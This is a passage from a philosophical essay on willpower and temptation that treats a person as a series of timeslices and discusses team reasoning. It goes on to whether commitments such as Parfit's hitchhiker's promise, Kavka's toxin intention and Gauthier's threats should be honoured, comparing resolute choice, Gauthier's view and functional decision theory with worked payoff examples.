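A forgotten plan can neither instruct a later timeslice nor prompt it to identify, but a timeslice that identifies for some other reason can sometimes work out the plan again. If Jo2 forgets what she decided but remembers that she studied yesterday, she has all the information she needs. The smoker who forgets which day she chose can't recover it by reasoning, because the choice was arbitrary. A note on the fridge would preserve the instructions, but it might not prompt identification as well as a memory does, because it may not bring back the feeling of having made the plan.

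Plans can also be bad from the start. Gold says that a later timeslice can simply follow the plan if it has no reason to suspect that the planner did a poor job. Otherwise it has to think again, which loses the saving in effort. One obvious reason for suspicion is that the planner put its own interests first. In the cinema example, the first timeslice would rather have the report written in week 2 than in week 1, although week 1 is best for the person. But if the report is still unwritten in week 2, the timeslice that identifies with the person should write it then, because the later films are better. A selfishly made plan is therefore still worth following if the rest of it is the best option left.

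Gold explains who may drop a plan by comparing a person to a nation in which each timeslice governs in turn. The plans of earlier timeslices are like laws, which remain in force until somebody repeals them. The current timeslice can repeal them but is supposed to use this power for the good of all. But a tempted timeslice has the same power, and Gold notes that it may persuade itself that the person's lasting judgement has changed when only its own has. Nobody can check this from a neutral position, since every judgement belongs either to the timeslice or to the person.

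Changing circumstances make this kind of self-deception easier. In *How Temptation Works*, Schwenkler discusses Holton's example of Homer, who resolves to run every morning. Homer can't sensibly mean to run with an injured ankle, after a night looking after sick children, or at four in the morning when he has to catch a flight. He couldn't list every exception in advance, so he has to leave some to the judgement of his later timeslices. But a timeslice who is warm and comfortable in bed is poorly placed to decide whether a slight cold counts as an exception.

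Schwenkler also describes a temptation that doesn't involve changing one's mind. He decides to finish a section of a paper by noon. He fetches coffee, answers a few emails, reads a chapter of a book and reformats his bibliography, telling himself each time that it is only a short break or that it has to be done eventually. By noon he has written a paragraph and a footnote. Refusing to reconsider his decision wouldn't have helped, because he never abandoned it. Most of these activities were individually compatible with it, though not all of them together.

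Schwenkler directs this criticism at Holton and Bratman, but it is also a problem for Gold. In terms of a team mechanism, the director set a goal for the whole morning without telling each timeslice what its part was. A timeslice may identify with the person, remember the plan and still wrongly think it can leave the writing to the next one. More detailed instructions, such as not opening email before noon, would make this mistake less likely, but they would also be more likely to be wrong if something unexpected happened.

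### Ainslie's account: choices as evidence

Ainslie explains willpower without assuming that timeslices identify with anything. Holton illustrates the approach with a smoker who wants to give up soon but also wants the next cigarette. As long as she thinks she can have both, she will keep smoking. She can resist if she comes to believe that she will give up for good if she refuses this cigarette and never will if she smokes it. More than one cigarette is then at stake, so her wish to give up can outweigh her wish to smoke.

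The original version of Jo's examination, without the pass mark, shows how this works. Two days of study are worth 1 to Jo1 and two days of rest are worth 0, but she does best, with 2, if she rests and Jo2 studies. If she is sure that Jo2 will do whatever she does, she has to choose between 1 and 0, so she studies. She doesn't have to be sure. Let s be the chance that Jo2 studies if Jo1 does, and r the chance that Jo2 studies if Jo1 rests. Studying is worth s − (1 − s) to Jo1 and resting is worth 2r, so she should study if

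s − r > 1/2.

Her choice has to make a large difference to what she expects of Jo2, but a much smaller difference would be enough in a longer course. If ten more days of study lay ahead, each with the same effort and reward, studying today would only have to raise the chance of studying on each of them by more than five percentage points. Ainslie's account therefore suits long-running habits such as smoking, where a person may be able to infer something about hundreds of later choices from a single one.

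Holton doubts that a reasonable smoker would believe both that she will succeed if she refuses the first cigarette and that she will fail if she smokes it. Refusing the first cigarette is fairly easy, and resisting tends to get harder over the first few weeks, so one refusal is weak evidence of success. Many people also give up only after several attempts, so one lapse is weak evidence of failure. He adds that keeping a resolution feels like a struggle rather than like one desire outweighing another. He still thinks such beliefs help, because someone with no confidence that she will refuse later cigarettes has little motive to make the effort now.

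Jo's reason to study today also depends on why her choices on different days are correlated. If resting today would weaken her confidence and so make her rest tomorrow, she has a straightforward reason to study. If today's choice only reveals how diligent she already was, resting won't make her less diligent, and it is debatable whether she should study just to get better news about herself.

Ainslie's account also has trouble with the last occasion. Jo2 is the last to choose whether to study for this examination. If Jo1 has studied, Jo2 gets 1 by studying and 2 by resting, so she rests, unless she thinks her choice will affect her behaviour before other examinations. Jo1 can foresee this, which undermines her own reason for studying. In Gold's account, a Jo2 who identifies with the person over time studies on the last day because that is best for the person.

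The two accounts can work together, because a director has to estimate how likely later timeslices are to identify, and past behaviour is the obvious evidence. Each resolution a person keeps gives her reason to make a more ambitious plan next time. A woman who has eaten a second biscuit after the first on each of the last five afternoons should probably plan to eat none.

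## Whether one ought to identify with the larger unit

A timeslice that identifies with the person over time has good reason to refuse a second biscuit. If having reason to do something just means that it serves one's ends, a timeslice that doesn't identify with the person has equally good reason to eat the biscuit. Gold accepts both conclusions. Yet many people think we *ought* to resist temptation, and showing this would require a reason for the timeslice to identify with the person. The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can ask what is best for her or what is best for the pair.

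### Can instrumental reasoning choose the unit?

Gold argues that instrumental reasoning can't supply the missing reason. Her argument has four steps:

1. Instrumental reasoning looks for the best means to an agent's ends, and takes those ends as given.
2. Ends belong to units of agency, and different units may have different ends.
3. To choose a unit instrumentally, one would have to compare the units by how well each served some set of ends.
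4. By step 2, those ends would already belong to a unit.

An agent that chooses instrumentally which unit to act for has to assume a unit already. For example, eating two biscuits is the best outcome for the timeslice holding the plate and the worst for the person over time. To decide which of the two to act for, the timeslice has to use one of their rankings, and each ranking favours the unit it belongs to.

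Step 1 is close to a definition. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant think that people can also use reason to assess ends. If they are right, people may be able to use reason to work out which unit they should identify with, but this reasoning would not be purely instrumental.

Step 2 is true, but the circularity it leads to matters only where the units' goals conflict. In Hi-Lo, each player ranks the outcomes the same way the pair does, so a player can say that an outcome worth 2 is better than one worth 1 without first deciding whether she is acting for herself or for both of them. The argument is strongest in dilemmas and temptations.

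One might also reply that there is nothing wrong with assuming a unit. An individual can ask whether she would do better, by her own ends, if she became a team reasoner. In the fishing game, the answer depends on whether the other player can tell. If he can't, a player who identifies and cooperates gets 4 instead of 5 when he cooperates and 0 instead of 3 when he defects, so she loses either way. But suppose he is a fair judge of character, and cooperates with probability s if she identifies with the pair and r if she doesn't. Identifying then brings her 4s on average, and not identifying brings 5r + 3(1 − r). She does better by identifying when

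4s > 3 + 2r.

With s = 0.9 and r = 0.1, identifying is worth 3.6 to her and not identifying is worth 3.2. If s falls to 0.7, identifying is worth only 2.8.

An individual can therefore sometimes have instrumental reasons to become a team member. Gold's argument rules out choosing between units from a neutral standpoint, but not from a standpoint someone already holds. Still, these reasons are a weak basis for team reasoning. They disappear whenever the other player is a poor judge of character. Even when he is a good one, the individual would do better still by winning his cooperation and then defecting, if she could, although defenders of resolute choice deny that this would be rational.

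The reply also assumes that we should judge by the individual's ends. The natural defence is that individuals make decisions. Gold answers that, strictly speaking, timeslices make them, and we overlook this because a person's preferences usually stay the same for long enough. If making the decision gave a unit's ends priority, the ends of the woman's teatime timeslice would take priority, and she ought to eat the second biscuit.

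### Hurley, Anderson and Sugden

Hurley, as quoted by Gold, advised people to "contribute to the best unit of agency possible in the circumstances". The meaning of "best" is not obvious here. Hurley later wrote that an individual can recognise that a group she belongs to could bring about outcomes she prefers to any she could achieve alone. If her own preferences are the standard, they give only limited support to joining. Player 1 in the fishing game prefers 4 to 3, which favours forming a team with Player 2. But she also prefers 5 to 4, which favours letting him act for the team while she doesn't.

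Hurley might instead have meant "best" from a neutral point of view, such as a utilitarian's, which counts everybody's good equally. Regan's theory works this way, so it doesn't rely on any particular player's ends. But his cooperative utilitarians have already adopted a moral end, and instrumental reasoning can't explain why anyone should. Philosophers have looked for an argument that would persuade a rational but amoral person to be moral since at least Plato's *Republic*.

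In *Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018), Browne argues that Hurley fails to show that people need to become team members to benefit from coordinating in Hi-Lo. The payoffs make this a serious objection, because becoming a team member can't improve on a player's best reply, whatever she believes about her partner. If she thinks her partner's chance of choosing high is above one third, she should choose high anyway, as an individual. If she thinks the chance is below one third, she can expect to do worse by joining a team and choosing high.

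A defender of team reasoning can answer that the player has no grounds for either belief until somebody reasons as a team member. If Player 2 knows that Player 1 will team-reason, he can choose high as his best reply, but this works only if she hasn't waited for a similar assurance about him. This explains why a pair may need at least one team reasoner, but it doesn't give Player 1 a reason, based on her own ends, to be that reasoner.

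In *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'*, Elizabeth Anderson (2001) criticises economists for using the single idea of preference to explain behaviour, measure welfare and define rationality. In her view, identity comes before rational choice, so the principle it is rational for someone to act on depends on who she takes herself to be. Maximising the satisfaction of her own preferences makes sense if she sees herself as an isolated individual, but people who see themselves as "we" need a principle they can act on together.

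This fits well with Gold's argument. If every instrumental choice assumes a unit, the individualist has assumed one too, and can't fault the team reasoner for assuming hers. But the priority of identity doesn't by itself settle which identity people should act on when they have several. A nurse deciding whether to join a strike may belong to a union, a ward team and a family, and reach a different decision when reasoning as a member of each.

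Sugden doesn't think that rationality requires anyone to identify with a group. He asks what terms it would be rational for each person to agree to if all were sure that everyone would keep the agreement. Mutual cooperation in the fishing game passes this test. That justifies the practice to everyone who takes part but, as Sugden accepts, doesn't show that a person who could safely cheat would be irrational to do so. Gauthier defends a similar test and claims that rationality itself requires people to cooperate when the test is met. Gold notes, however, that Gauthier admitted in 2013 that his argument had a missing step.

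### Thoma's dilemma

The idea of an agreement faces a further problem when the parties are timeslices of one person. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (Thoma 2017) describes someone who wants to watch just one television episode in her coffee break. As with the biscuits, she will want a second after the first, so if she foresees this, she watches none.

The philosopher Edward McClennen thought the timeslices could cooperate here. If the person resolves to watch one episode and then stops, all her timeslices do better than if she had watched nothing. Thoma replies that the comparison with cooperation between people fails, however one thinks of timeslices.

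If a person's timeslices are separate agents, the one that has to turn off the television never promised to, and had no say in the resolution, because it didn't yet exist. Thoma compares it to a farmer who harvests half his field, takes a break, and returns to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest. It might be nice of the farmer to return the favour, but he never asked for it, and if he cares only about his own harvest, it isn't irrational for him to decline.

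Now suppose the timeslices are the same agent at different stages. In that case she has changed her mind, and people normally act on their current preferences, not on ones they have given up. If a farmer promises to help with his neighbour's harvest, and the neighbour then decides he would rather work alone, it would be bizarre for the farmer to insist on helping. For McClennen's argument to work, the later timeslice must be close enough to the earlier one to regard the earlier resolution as its own, but not so close that its new preference replaces the old one. Thoma doubts that both conditions can hold.

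Gold answers by separating how timeslices relate to one another from how they relate to the person. She grants that they are separate as timeslices and that the present one's preferences override those of earlier ones. But they are all parts of one person, whose ranking has not changed. A timeslice that identifies with the person acts on that ranking, so it doesn't need to have made a promise or to defer to an earlier timeslice's preferences.

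Team reasoning deals with the complaint that nobody consented, because consent matters to a bargain and Bacharach's team reasoners don't bargain. A farmer who identified with the pair made up of himself and his neighbor would help with the neighbor's later harvest if that was best for the two of them, even if he had never asked for help with his own.

Another of Thoma's arguments is harder to answer. Perhaps what is rational for a person depends on her underlying desires rather than her preferences at the moment of choice. If those desires change along with her preferences, the dilemma returns. If they consistently favour watching one episode, then turning off the television is the best way to get what she wants, and we don't need to talk about cooperating timeslices. One could make the same point about Gold's theory. Once a timeslice has adopted the person's ends, refusing the biscuit takes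 only ordinary instrumental reasoning, and it isn't clear what the idea of a team adds.

Gold can reply that her theory adds a different account of what happens when people give in to temptation. Thoma suggests that tempted people are often briefly confused about what they really want. In Gold's theory, the timeslice that eats the second biscuit may know exactly what it wants, which seems true of many people who give in calmly. But Thoma can explain why giving in is a mistake, because on her account the person acts against her own desires. Gold can't call it a mistake without a further reason to identify with the person.

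It is also unclear who decides what the person wants. Thoma mentions an example from the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, in which a woman makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour. Her later preference may well be the better guide to what she cares about. Gold's theory allows for this, because what an earlier timeslice resolves to do need not be best for the whole person, whose life includes the hours of pain. But the timeslice that made the resolution and the one in labour would probably disagree about how much those hours should count.

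Andreou has proposed a different solution, in which instrumental rationality assesses whole series of choices. Unless something unexpected happens, a person's choices shouldn't leave her in a worse category of outcome than she could have reached, such as poor health instead of good health. Thoma (2024) points out that this proposal departs from many decision theorists' view that rationality only constrains a person at a single moment. The proposal would give a tempted person a reason to look beyond the present, but it does so by treating the person over time as the agent from the start.

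Philosophers seem to have said little about Gold's reply to Thoma. Schwenkler, for example, cites both of Gold's papers on willpower only as related work.

### Practical unity and self-governance

Instrumental reasoning can't justify identifying with the person over time, so Gold sketches two other possible sources of support, one from Korsgaard and one from Bratman.

Korsgaard argued in 1989, in reply to Parfit, that a person's unity is practical. Even at a single moment, someone may have conflicting desires but only one body to act with, so she has to settle the conflict as one agent. Most of what she does also takes time, so her projects give her a reason to regard the self who will later occupy her body as herself. Gold contrasts this with Marya Schechtman's view that people make themselves into lasting persons by believing that their interests extend over time. For Korsgaard, the projects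 provide the reason, so a person could have it without holding that belief.

Gold points out that some of our basic ends, such as preserving our health, presuppose that we will continue to exist, which is a good argument against treating the timeslice as the natural starting point. Even the timeslice that wants a second episode won't exist long enough to finish it.

Korsgaard's argument supports unity only for as long as a project lasts. To enjoy an episode of a television series, a person needs to identify with herself only until it ends. Korsgaard could reply that people have many overlapping projects, and that someone has to choose between them. That is true of most people over most of their lives, but it helps less with a person who, while tempted, cares about nothing beyond this evening.

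Bratman begins with what the tempted person already cares about. He takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt the idea of a standpoint, the connected attitudes that make up where a person stands on a question and guide her thought and action. These attitudes must be reasonably coherent, and they include plans and general policies, such as having only one biscuit with coffee. Bratman adds the goal of governing one's own life over time, which a person values for its own sake. At teatime, the woman's judgement that a second biscuit would be best conflicts with the rest of her standpoint. Her concern for self-governance gives her a reason to remove the conflict, and the regret she expects to feel favours doing so by refusing the biscuit.

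In Bratman's account, the woman can find a reason to refuse even after she has reopened the question, because she still has self-governance as an end. He doesn't try to derive that end from other ends, so he avoids Gold's circle. But she could also remove the clash by dropping her plan, and if she knew she would feel no regret, she would have a weaker reason to resist. Bratman argues that a planning agent who has this end and reflects on it will find good reason to keep it, but he doesn't claim that rationality requires people to have it. His argument should reassure people who already want to resist temptation, but it may not move someone who is content to live from one moment to the next.

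### Why stop at the person?

A reason to look beyond the present timeslice may also be a reason to look beyond one's own life. In the original version of Jo's examination, a day of study loses 3 and gains 5, so Jo1 ought to study if it should count every moment of Jo's life equally. But suppose Jo1 could instead spend the day helping a classmate, Sam, with the same loss, and that this would make Sam's examination day better by 7. If Jo1 should count everybody's moments equally, it ought to help Sam, for a net gain of 4 instead of 2.

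Gold raises this point against any theory that justifies identifying with the person by its good consequences. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues proposed in 1997 that we measure how well someone's life goes by adding up how good each moment feels to her at the time. (Kahneman later described this as an important part of well-being rather than the whole.) A moment's weight in the sum doesn't depend on when it occurs. Gold asks why we should be neutral between times but not between people. Parfit thought that morality requires us to consider our future selves to the extent that they are like separate people, and the same reasons would require us to consider everyone else.

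A common answer is that when Jo studies, the person who makes the sacrifice also gets the reward, whereas Sam's success doesn't compensate her for helping him. However, this assumes that Jo as a whole needs to be compensated. Jo1 has the unpleasant day and Jo3 has the good one, so from Jo1's point of view, Jo3's success is no more compensation than Sam's would be.

Another answer is that only Jo1 and Jo2 can study on Jo3's behalf, while Sam can study for himself. People generally know their own needs best, so everyone may do better if each looks after her own life first. This is a sensible reason to divide labour, but it depends on everybody's good, so it does not hold when someone else needs the help more.

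Korsgaard's argument doesn't depend on adding up benefits, so the comparison with Sam doesn't apply to it. But many projects need more than one person. Two parents bringing up a child, or four musicians rehearsing a quartet, can't achieve what they want unless they act together. Gold, citing Anderson, wonders whether our need to pursue our projects would sometimes lead us to identify with a group instead of with the person over time.

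Bratman has a more direct reason to treat the person as the largest unit, because the end he describes is to govern one's *own* life. Yet a couple or a committee can also care about governing its affairs consistently, and its members may share that concern. His argument shows why a person who values self-governance should resist the biscuit, but not that she should put her own plans before those she shares with other people.

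There may be no single correct unit. Some philosophers hold that a person can have a reason to do her part in what would be best for a group, even when nobody else is willing to cooperate, and that this reason can compete with her reasons as an individual. On that view, Jo can simultaneously have reasons as a timeslice, as a person and as Sam's classmate. Gold mentions the related possibility that instrumental rationality provides only provisional reasons, and that what someone ought to do all things considered is a question for ethics. Jo would then have to weigh her examination against Sam's. She could use team reasoning to work out what each unit's ends require, but not how much weight to give them.

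## Honouring a commitment once its benefit has been received

Even a timeslice that identifies with the person over time may struggle to see why it should carry out an inherited plan once the plan's benefit has been received, because its own part can then only leave the person worse off. Jo2 does not face this problem in the pass-fail examination. Once Jo1 has studied, one more day of study earns the pass, so the rest of the plan still benefits Jo.

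### The hitchhiker and the toxin

Parfit's hitchhiker is stuck in the desert and will die unless a passing driver takes him to town. She will take him only if she believes he will pay her when they arrive. She can't force him to pay, but she is good at telling whether people mean what they say. The Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes a version in which both people are perfectly selfish, so he won't pay out of gratitude and she won't help out of kindness.

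Suppose the rescue is worth 1,000 to him, paying costs him 100, and the driver has probability q of correctly predicting whether he will pay.

| | Driver is right (q) | Driver is wrong (1 − q) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| He plans to pay | rescued and pays: 900 | left behind: 0 | 900q |
| He plans not to pay | left behind: 0 | rescued for nothing: 1,000 | 1,000(1 − q) |

Planning to pay is better when 900q > 1,000(1 − q), that is, when q exceeds 10/19, or about 0.53, so the driver only has to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right nine times in ten, planning to pay is worth 810 and planning not to pay is worth 100. But once he is in town, he has 900 if he pays and 1,000 if he doesn't, no matter how well she predicts.

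*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a stranger case. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the money will reach her account hours before she is due to drink, and she is then free to change her mind. The contract forbids her to hire a hypnotist, or a hitman who will kill her if she doesn't drink.

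Kavka thinks she will find it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to win the money. She has every reason to *intend* to drink, but tomorrow she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. In his view, people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe.

The puzzle arises even if the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024) cites estimates that present-day lie detectors recognise both true and false statements 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the figure is 75 per cent and the woman would give up $10,000 to avoid the illness. If she forms the intention and acts on it whatever happens, she can expect $740,000. If she only pretends to have the intention, she can expect $250,000.

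### Evaluating the whole plan or reasoning from here

In Gold's account of temptation, what the timeslice wants conflicts with what is best for the person. The hitchhiker's timeslices have no such conflict, since both in the desert and in town he prefers a free rescue to one he pays for, and either to no rescue. Identifying with the person over time therefore isn't enough to make him pay; it also matters which options he compares.

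If the hitchhiker's timeslice in town evaluates the whole plan, it compares planning to pay with planning not to pay, as they looked from the desert. With a driver who is right nine times in ten, the expected values are 810 and 100, so the timeslice pays. If it reasons from its position in town, it treats the rescue as a fixed fact, compares 900 with 1,000, and keeps the money. But a hitchhiker who knows that he will reason this way in town can't sincerely say that he will pay, and this driver will leave him behind nine times in ten.

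The two methods agree in Jo's examination, because studying on both days is the best plan at the start and finishing that plan is still best once Jo1 has studied.

Bacharach's theory supports evaluating the whole plan. Gold reports that, for Bacharach, a team mechanism normally but not always achieves the team's goal, because its reasoning is always *ex ante*. His circumspect team reasoner takes into account the cases in which she fails to identify with the team, even though she knows that she has identified with it. By the same logic, the timeslice in town should take into account the cases in which the driver leaves him behind. Bacharach's idea concerned uncertainty about who identifies with the team, and this argument extends it to uncertainty about what an outsider will predict.

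Users of restricted team reasoning take the behaviour of those outside the team as fixed only when it doesn't depend on the team's plan. The driver's behaviour does depend on the plan, so restricted team reasoning doesn't support the other reading.

Gold's papers are harder to classify. She writes that if Jo1 has rested, resting is Jo2's best response even from the team's point of view, which sounds like reasoning from the current point onward. But a complete plan would also tell Jo2 to study if Jo1 has studied and to rest otherwise. Gold also lets a later timeslice follow a stored plan that it has no reason to distrust. The hitchhiker's plan saved his life, so he seems to have no reason to distrust it. She adds that a timeslice that reconsidered as a team reasoner could reach the same decision, but for the hitchhiker in town this is true only if he evaluates the whole plan. Gold's theory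 is therefore compatible with paying, but it doesn't explain why the hitchhiker should pay.

### Resolute choice

McClennen's theory of resolute choice gives the hitchhiker a more direct reason to pay. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, McClennen holds that rational people can coordinate with their future selves and follow plans they have deliberately adopted. A resolute hitchhiker pays because he adopted a plan to pay and everything has gone as he expected.

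According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen requires a plan to be defensible both when the person makes it and when he has to act on it, so the later self isn't simply asked to obey the earlier one. Part of the defence is that planning saves resources that the person values at both times. For example, if the hitchhiker could hire a lawyer by phone for 50 to make his promise enforceable, he would do so and end up with 850. If he is resolute, he keeps the 50. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* similarly says that the later self's incentive applies where resolute choice gives the best result for the two selves together.

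The main objection is that none of this gives him a reason to pay *now*. In town, he can agree that being resolute was excellent and that he is 900 better off for it. But he has already been rescued, and paying can't make the rescue any more secure. Keeping the money is now better for the person as well as for the timeslice, so this difficulty differs from Gold's objection that resolute choice favours the person over the timeslice without justification.

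McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, constitutions, and the ethics of rules*, accepts that this conflicts with standard theory, in which a rule can only be a maxim, or advice to follow when it helps. He thinks people do better if they treat some rules as real constraints. This is surely true of hitchhikers, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because a critic can accept it and still doubt that the constraint is rational at the moment when it costs 100.

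Resolute choice also depends on the hitchhiker having made a plan. He might have been too dazed to think ahead, even though the driver could see from his face that he was the sort of person who pays. White (2017) proposes judging some choices by the plan it *would have been* reasonable to adopt, whether or not the person adopted it. White developed this idea for the puzzle of the self-torturer, who repeatedly accepts money for a barely noticeable increase in pain and ends up in agony. If the idea also applies to the hitchhiker, he should pay even if he was too dazed to make a plan.

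### Gauthier on assurances

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, retells Hume's story of the two farmers. One farmer's crops ripen first, and he wants his neighbour's help, but he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. He can get her help only by sincerely assuring her that he will return it. If at each moment he does whatever will be best from then on, he can't give this assurance, and he harvests alone.

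Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood what counts as a good reason. He argues that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes a person's life go as well as possible, counting both the actions it selects and those it enables. For example, being disposed to honour assurances enables a person to give them.

Gauthier's test for whether someone should honour an assurance is whether doing so leaves them better off than if they had given none. A promise to meet a friend tomorrow come what may fails the test if the person forgot that he needs the day to prepare for an important interview. An offer of $100 for an item passes if the item is worth more than that to the buyer, even if the seller would have accepted $50. If buyers could withdraw every offer that turned out to be too generous, nobody would deal with them.

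The hitchhiker passes the test easily, because paying leaves him with 900 and giving no assurance would have left him with nothing. The woman in Kavka's puzzle passes too, so Gauthier thinks she should drink. If she could convince the billionaire by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth that would release the toxin at the appointed hour, the million dollars would make it worthwhile. Gauthier argues that simply deciding to drink must then be even better, because it spares her the night on the couch. But the straps would leave her no choice, whereas if she has only made up her mind, she will be free tomorrow to ask what she would gain by drinking.

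Parfit (2001) makes a general objection, asking how an act can be rational in self-interested terms if we know it will be worse for us. He says Gauthier has moved the test of rationality from acts to dispositions. One can accept that it is rational to *become* someone who pays without accepting that paying is rational. Similarly, a false belief may be useful, but that doesn't make it true.

Gauthier rejects this comparison with belief because truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how people reason, and he sees no such standard for actions. He concludes that we have to judge actions by the deliberation that leads to them, and the deliberation by how well it serves the person's aim. He adds that, on the rival view, a rational person has to get around her own rationality to get what she wants.

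The dispute matters in practice. If the hitchhiker agrees with Parfit and finds in town that he can get rid of his disposition to pay, he should do so. If he already knows this in the desert, he will have trouble convincing the driver that he will pay. This is a good reason to want Gauthier to be right, but Parfit could reply that Gauthier's view is one more example of a useful belief.

### Threats

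Keeping an assurance usually leaves both sides better off than if nobody had given one, but carrying out a failed threat may harm everyone. In Gauthier's example, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One proposes to stop, expecting the other to do all the work. The other threatens to let the lane fall into ruin.

Suppose shared upkeep is worth 10 to the farmer who makes the threat, doing all the work herself is worth 6, and a ruined lane is worth nothing to either farmer. If the threat has an 80 per cent chance of success, making it and intending to carry it out is worth 8 to her on average, compared with 6 for giving in. But if the threat fails, carrying it out leaves her with 0 instead of 6 and ruins the lane for her neighbour as well.

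This is awkward for the view that the hitchhiker should pay because his whole plan was best when he made it. The farmer's plan to threaten was also best when he made it, so a timeslice that evaluates the whole plan would ruin the lane as well as pay the driver.

In his earlier work, Gauthier accepted such conclusions and defended the rationality of nuclear deterrence, but he withdraws that defence in the 1994 paper. When a threat fails, the person who made it learns that making it was a mistake, however sensible it looked at the time. Carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than if she had never made it, so doing that fails the test that the hitchhiker's assurance passes. It is then irrational even to form the intention (as MacIntosh 2013 summarises the position), so a rational farmer can't sincerely threaten to abandon the lane.

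Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, sets out a moral objection to retaliation. Retaliation comes only after deterrence has failed, so the harm it does no longer serves any purpose. On this argument, people who understand that and still seriously contemplate retaliating are immoral as well as irrational.

Gauthier does allow some threats as part of a general policy. A firm may benefit from retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices, even if a particular retaliation loses money. If the farmer had ten such disputes at the same odds, she could expect eight threats to succeed and two to fail. Carrying out both failed threats would still leave her with 80 in total, compared with 60 if she always gave in. But no policy can include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one whose failure would lose more than the whole policy could gain. He admits that this leaves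 a rational person unable to make such a threat even when it would have saved her. He also suspects that threats would be useless among fully rational people, who might adopt a policy of resisting them.

### Functional decision theory

Causal decision theory, the version closest to reasoning from here, evaluates an action by what it would cause. Paying in town can't cause an earlier rescue, so a hitchhiker who follows the theory keeps the money. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes that he treat his choice as the output of a decision function, the procedure that takes in his situation and produces an action. He should ask which output would have the best results, given everything that depends on it. To predict his action, the driver had to work out, at least roughly, what the same procedure would produce. If its output were "keep the money", she would probably have predicted that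 and left him behind.

*Functional Decision Theory* calls this relation subjunctive dependence and illustrates it with two calculators working out the same sum. Neither causes the other's answer, but someone who sees one answer can be fairly sure of the other. The calculators' colours don't depend on each other in this way, even if both happen to be pink. Similarly, if the driver trusted the hitchhiker only because of his smart clothes, her belief wouldn't depend on his decision function, and the theory would give him no reason to pay.

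Under the theory, the hitchhiker acts as he would have wished to commit himself to act, even if he never considered the matter in the desert. This doesn't require a promise, a plan or a team. *Functional Decision Theory* values the rescue at $1,000,000, sets the payment at $1,000 and assumes the driver is 99 per cent accurate in predicting who will pay. People who would pay can then expect $989,010, compared with $10,000 for those who wouldn't.

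*Functional Decision Theory* gives the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning as the theory's main drawback. If the hitchhiker's decision function produces "pay" in his situation, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6,288 plus 1,048 makes 7,336. Asking what would have happened if it had produced "keep the money" therefore supposes something logically impossible, and no accepted theory covers what follows from such suppositions. The reply is that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. This is a fair point, but a limited one, because the mathematicians don't know which of the two is impossible, while a hitchhiker who understands his own decision procedure may know which of his options is.

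Parfit's objection also applies here. The high expected payoff shows that this decision function is good to have, but a critic will say that acting on it in town is still irrational. *Functional Decision Theory* answers that if it is rational to commit oneself to an action beforehand, it must also be rational to act predictably as if one had made the commitment. On that principle, the farmer whose threat has failed should ruin the lane if committing herself to do so was her best option.

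*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling another person's decision function with judging her by reputation. The comparison makes the driver's skill seem less far-fetched, but it also lets causal decision theorists explain much everyday honesty, since someone who will need lifts in future has an ordinary reason to pay for this one.

### Laws and treaties

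Gold compares a person with a nation and says the present timeslice may repeal the plans of earlier ones, as a government may repeal laws. Governments also sign treaties that bind their successors, and Gold counts promises to other people as commitments like treaties.

If the hitchhiker's undertaking is like a law, the timeslice in town may repeal it for the good of the person, which saves 100. If it is like a treaty, the driver has a claim to the money, and only she can give it up. Kavka uses this difference when he suggests that the woman could secure her intention by promising someone who won't release her that she will drink the toxin, although the contract rules this out. A promise to herself would help only if she were one of the "strange people" who never release themselves.

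A person can have a claim on someone who never planned to honour it. According to *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), people can present themselves as committed when they aren't committed in their own minds. Suppose the hitchhiker lied about intending to pay and the driver believed him. His later timeslices inherit no plan to pay, yet he owes her the money just as much as an honest man would. The obligation must therefore come from her claim rather than from his plan.

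Looking at claims also separates cases that a theory based on plans treats alike. The driver has a claim to be paid. The billionaire has no claim that anyone drink the toxin, since he said from the start that drinking it wasn't necessary. The neighbour would gladly release the farmer from her threat. So someone who looks to claims will pay the driver, leave the toxin alone and keep the lane in repair.

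*Functional Decision Theory* compares the hitchhiker's problem with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent sees $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in another. A predictor put the $1,000,000 there only because she expected him to leave the $1,000 behind. The most common view is that he should take both boxes, though many people think the hitchhiker should pay. *Functional Decision Theory* treats the two problems as equivalent and suggests that people may be responding to vivid details or moral overtones. But the moral overtones may be relevant, because nobody has a claim to the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

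The treaty comparison also helps answer Thoma's objection that a later timeslice never agreed to the earlier one's resolution. A nation's debts survive a change of government because the nation owes them. Likewise, if the person owes the driver 100, it doesn't matter which timeslice made the promise.

The comparison can't give a perfectly selfish hitchhiker a motive to pay. Gauthier deliberately writes of assurances instead of promises to keep morality out of his argument, and appealing to the driver's claim brings morality back in. Knowing that he has signed a treaty won't move the hitchhiker unless he cares about her claim, and if he does care, paying is no longer a pure cost to him and the puzzle disappears.

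He might come to care by thinking of himself and the driver as a team, but this depends on the team's goal. Suppose the journey costs her 20. If he pays, he has 900 and she has 80. If he doesn't, he has 1,000 and she has lost 20. The total is 980 either way, so a team reasoner who wants the largest total has no reason to pay if he reasons after the ride. Under Sugden's theory he does have a reason to pay, because the ride and the payment together form a practice that benefits both of them, and the driver has already done her part.

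### When new information permits a change of plan

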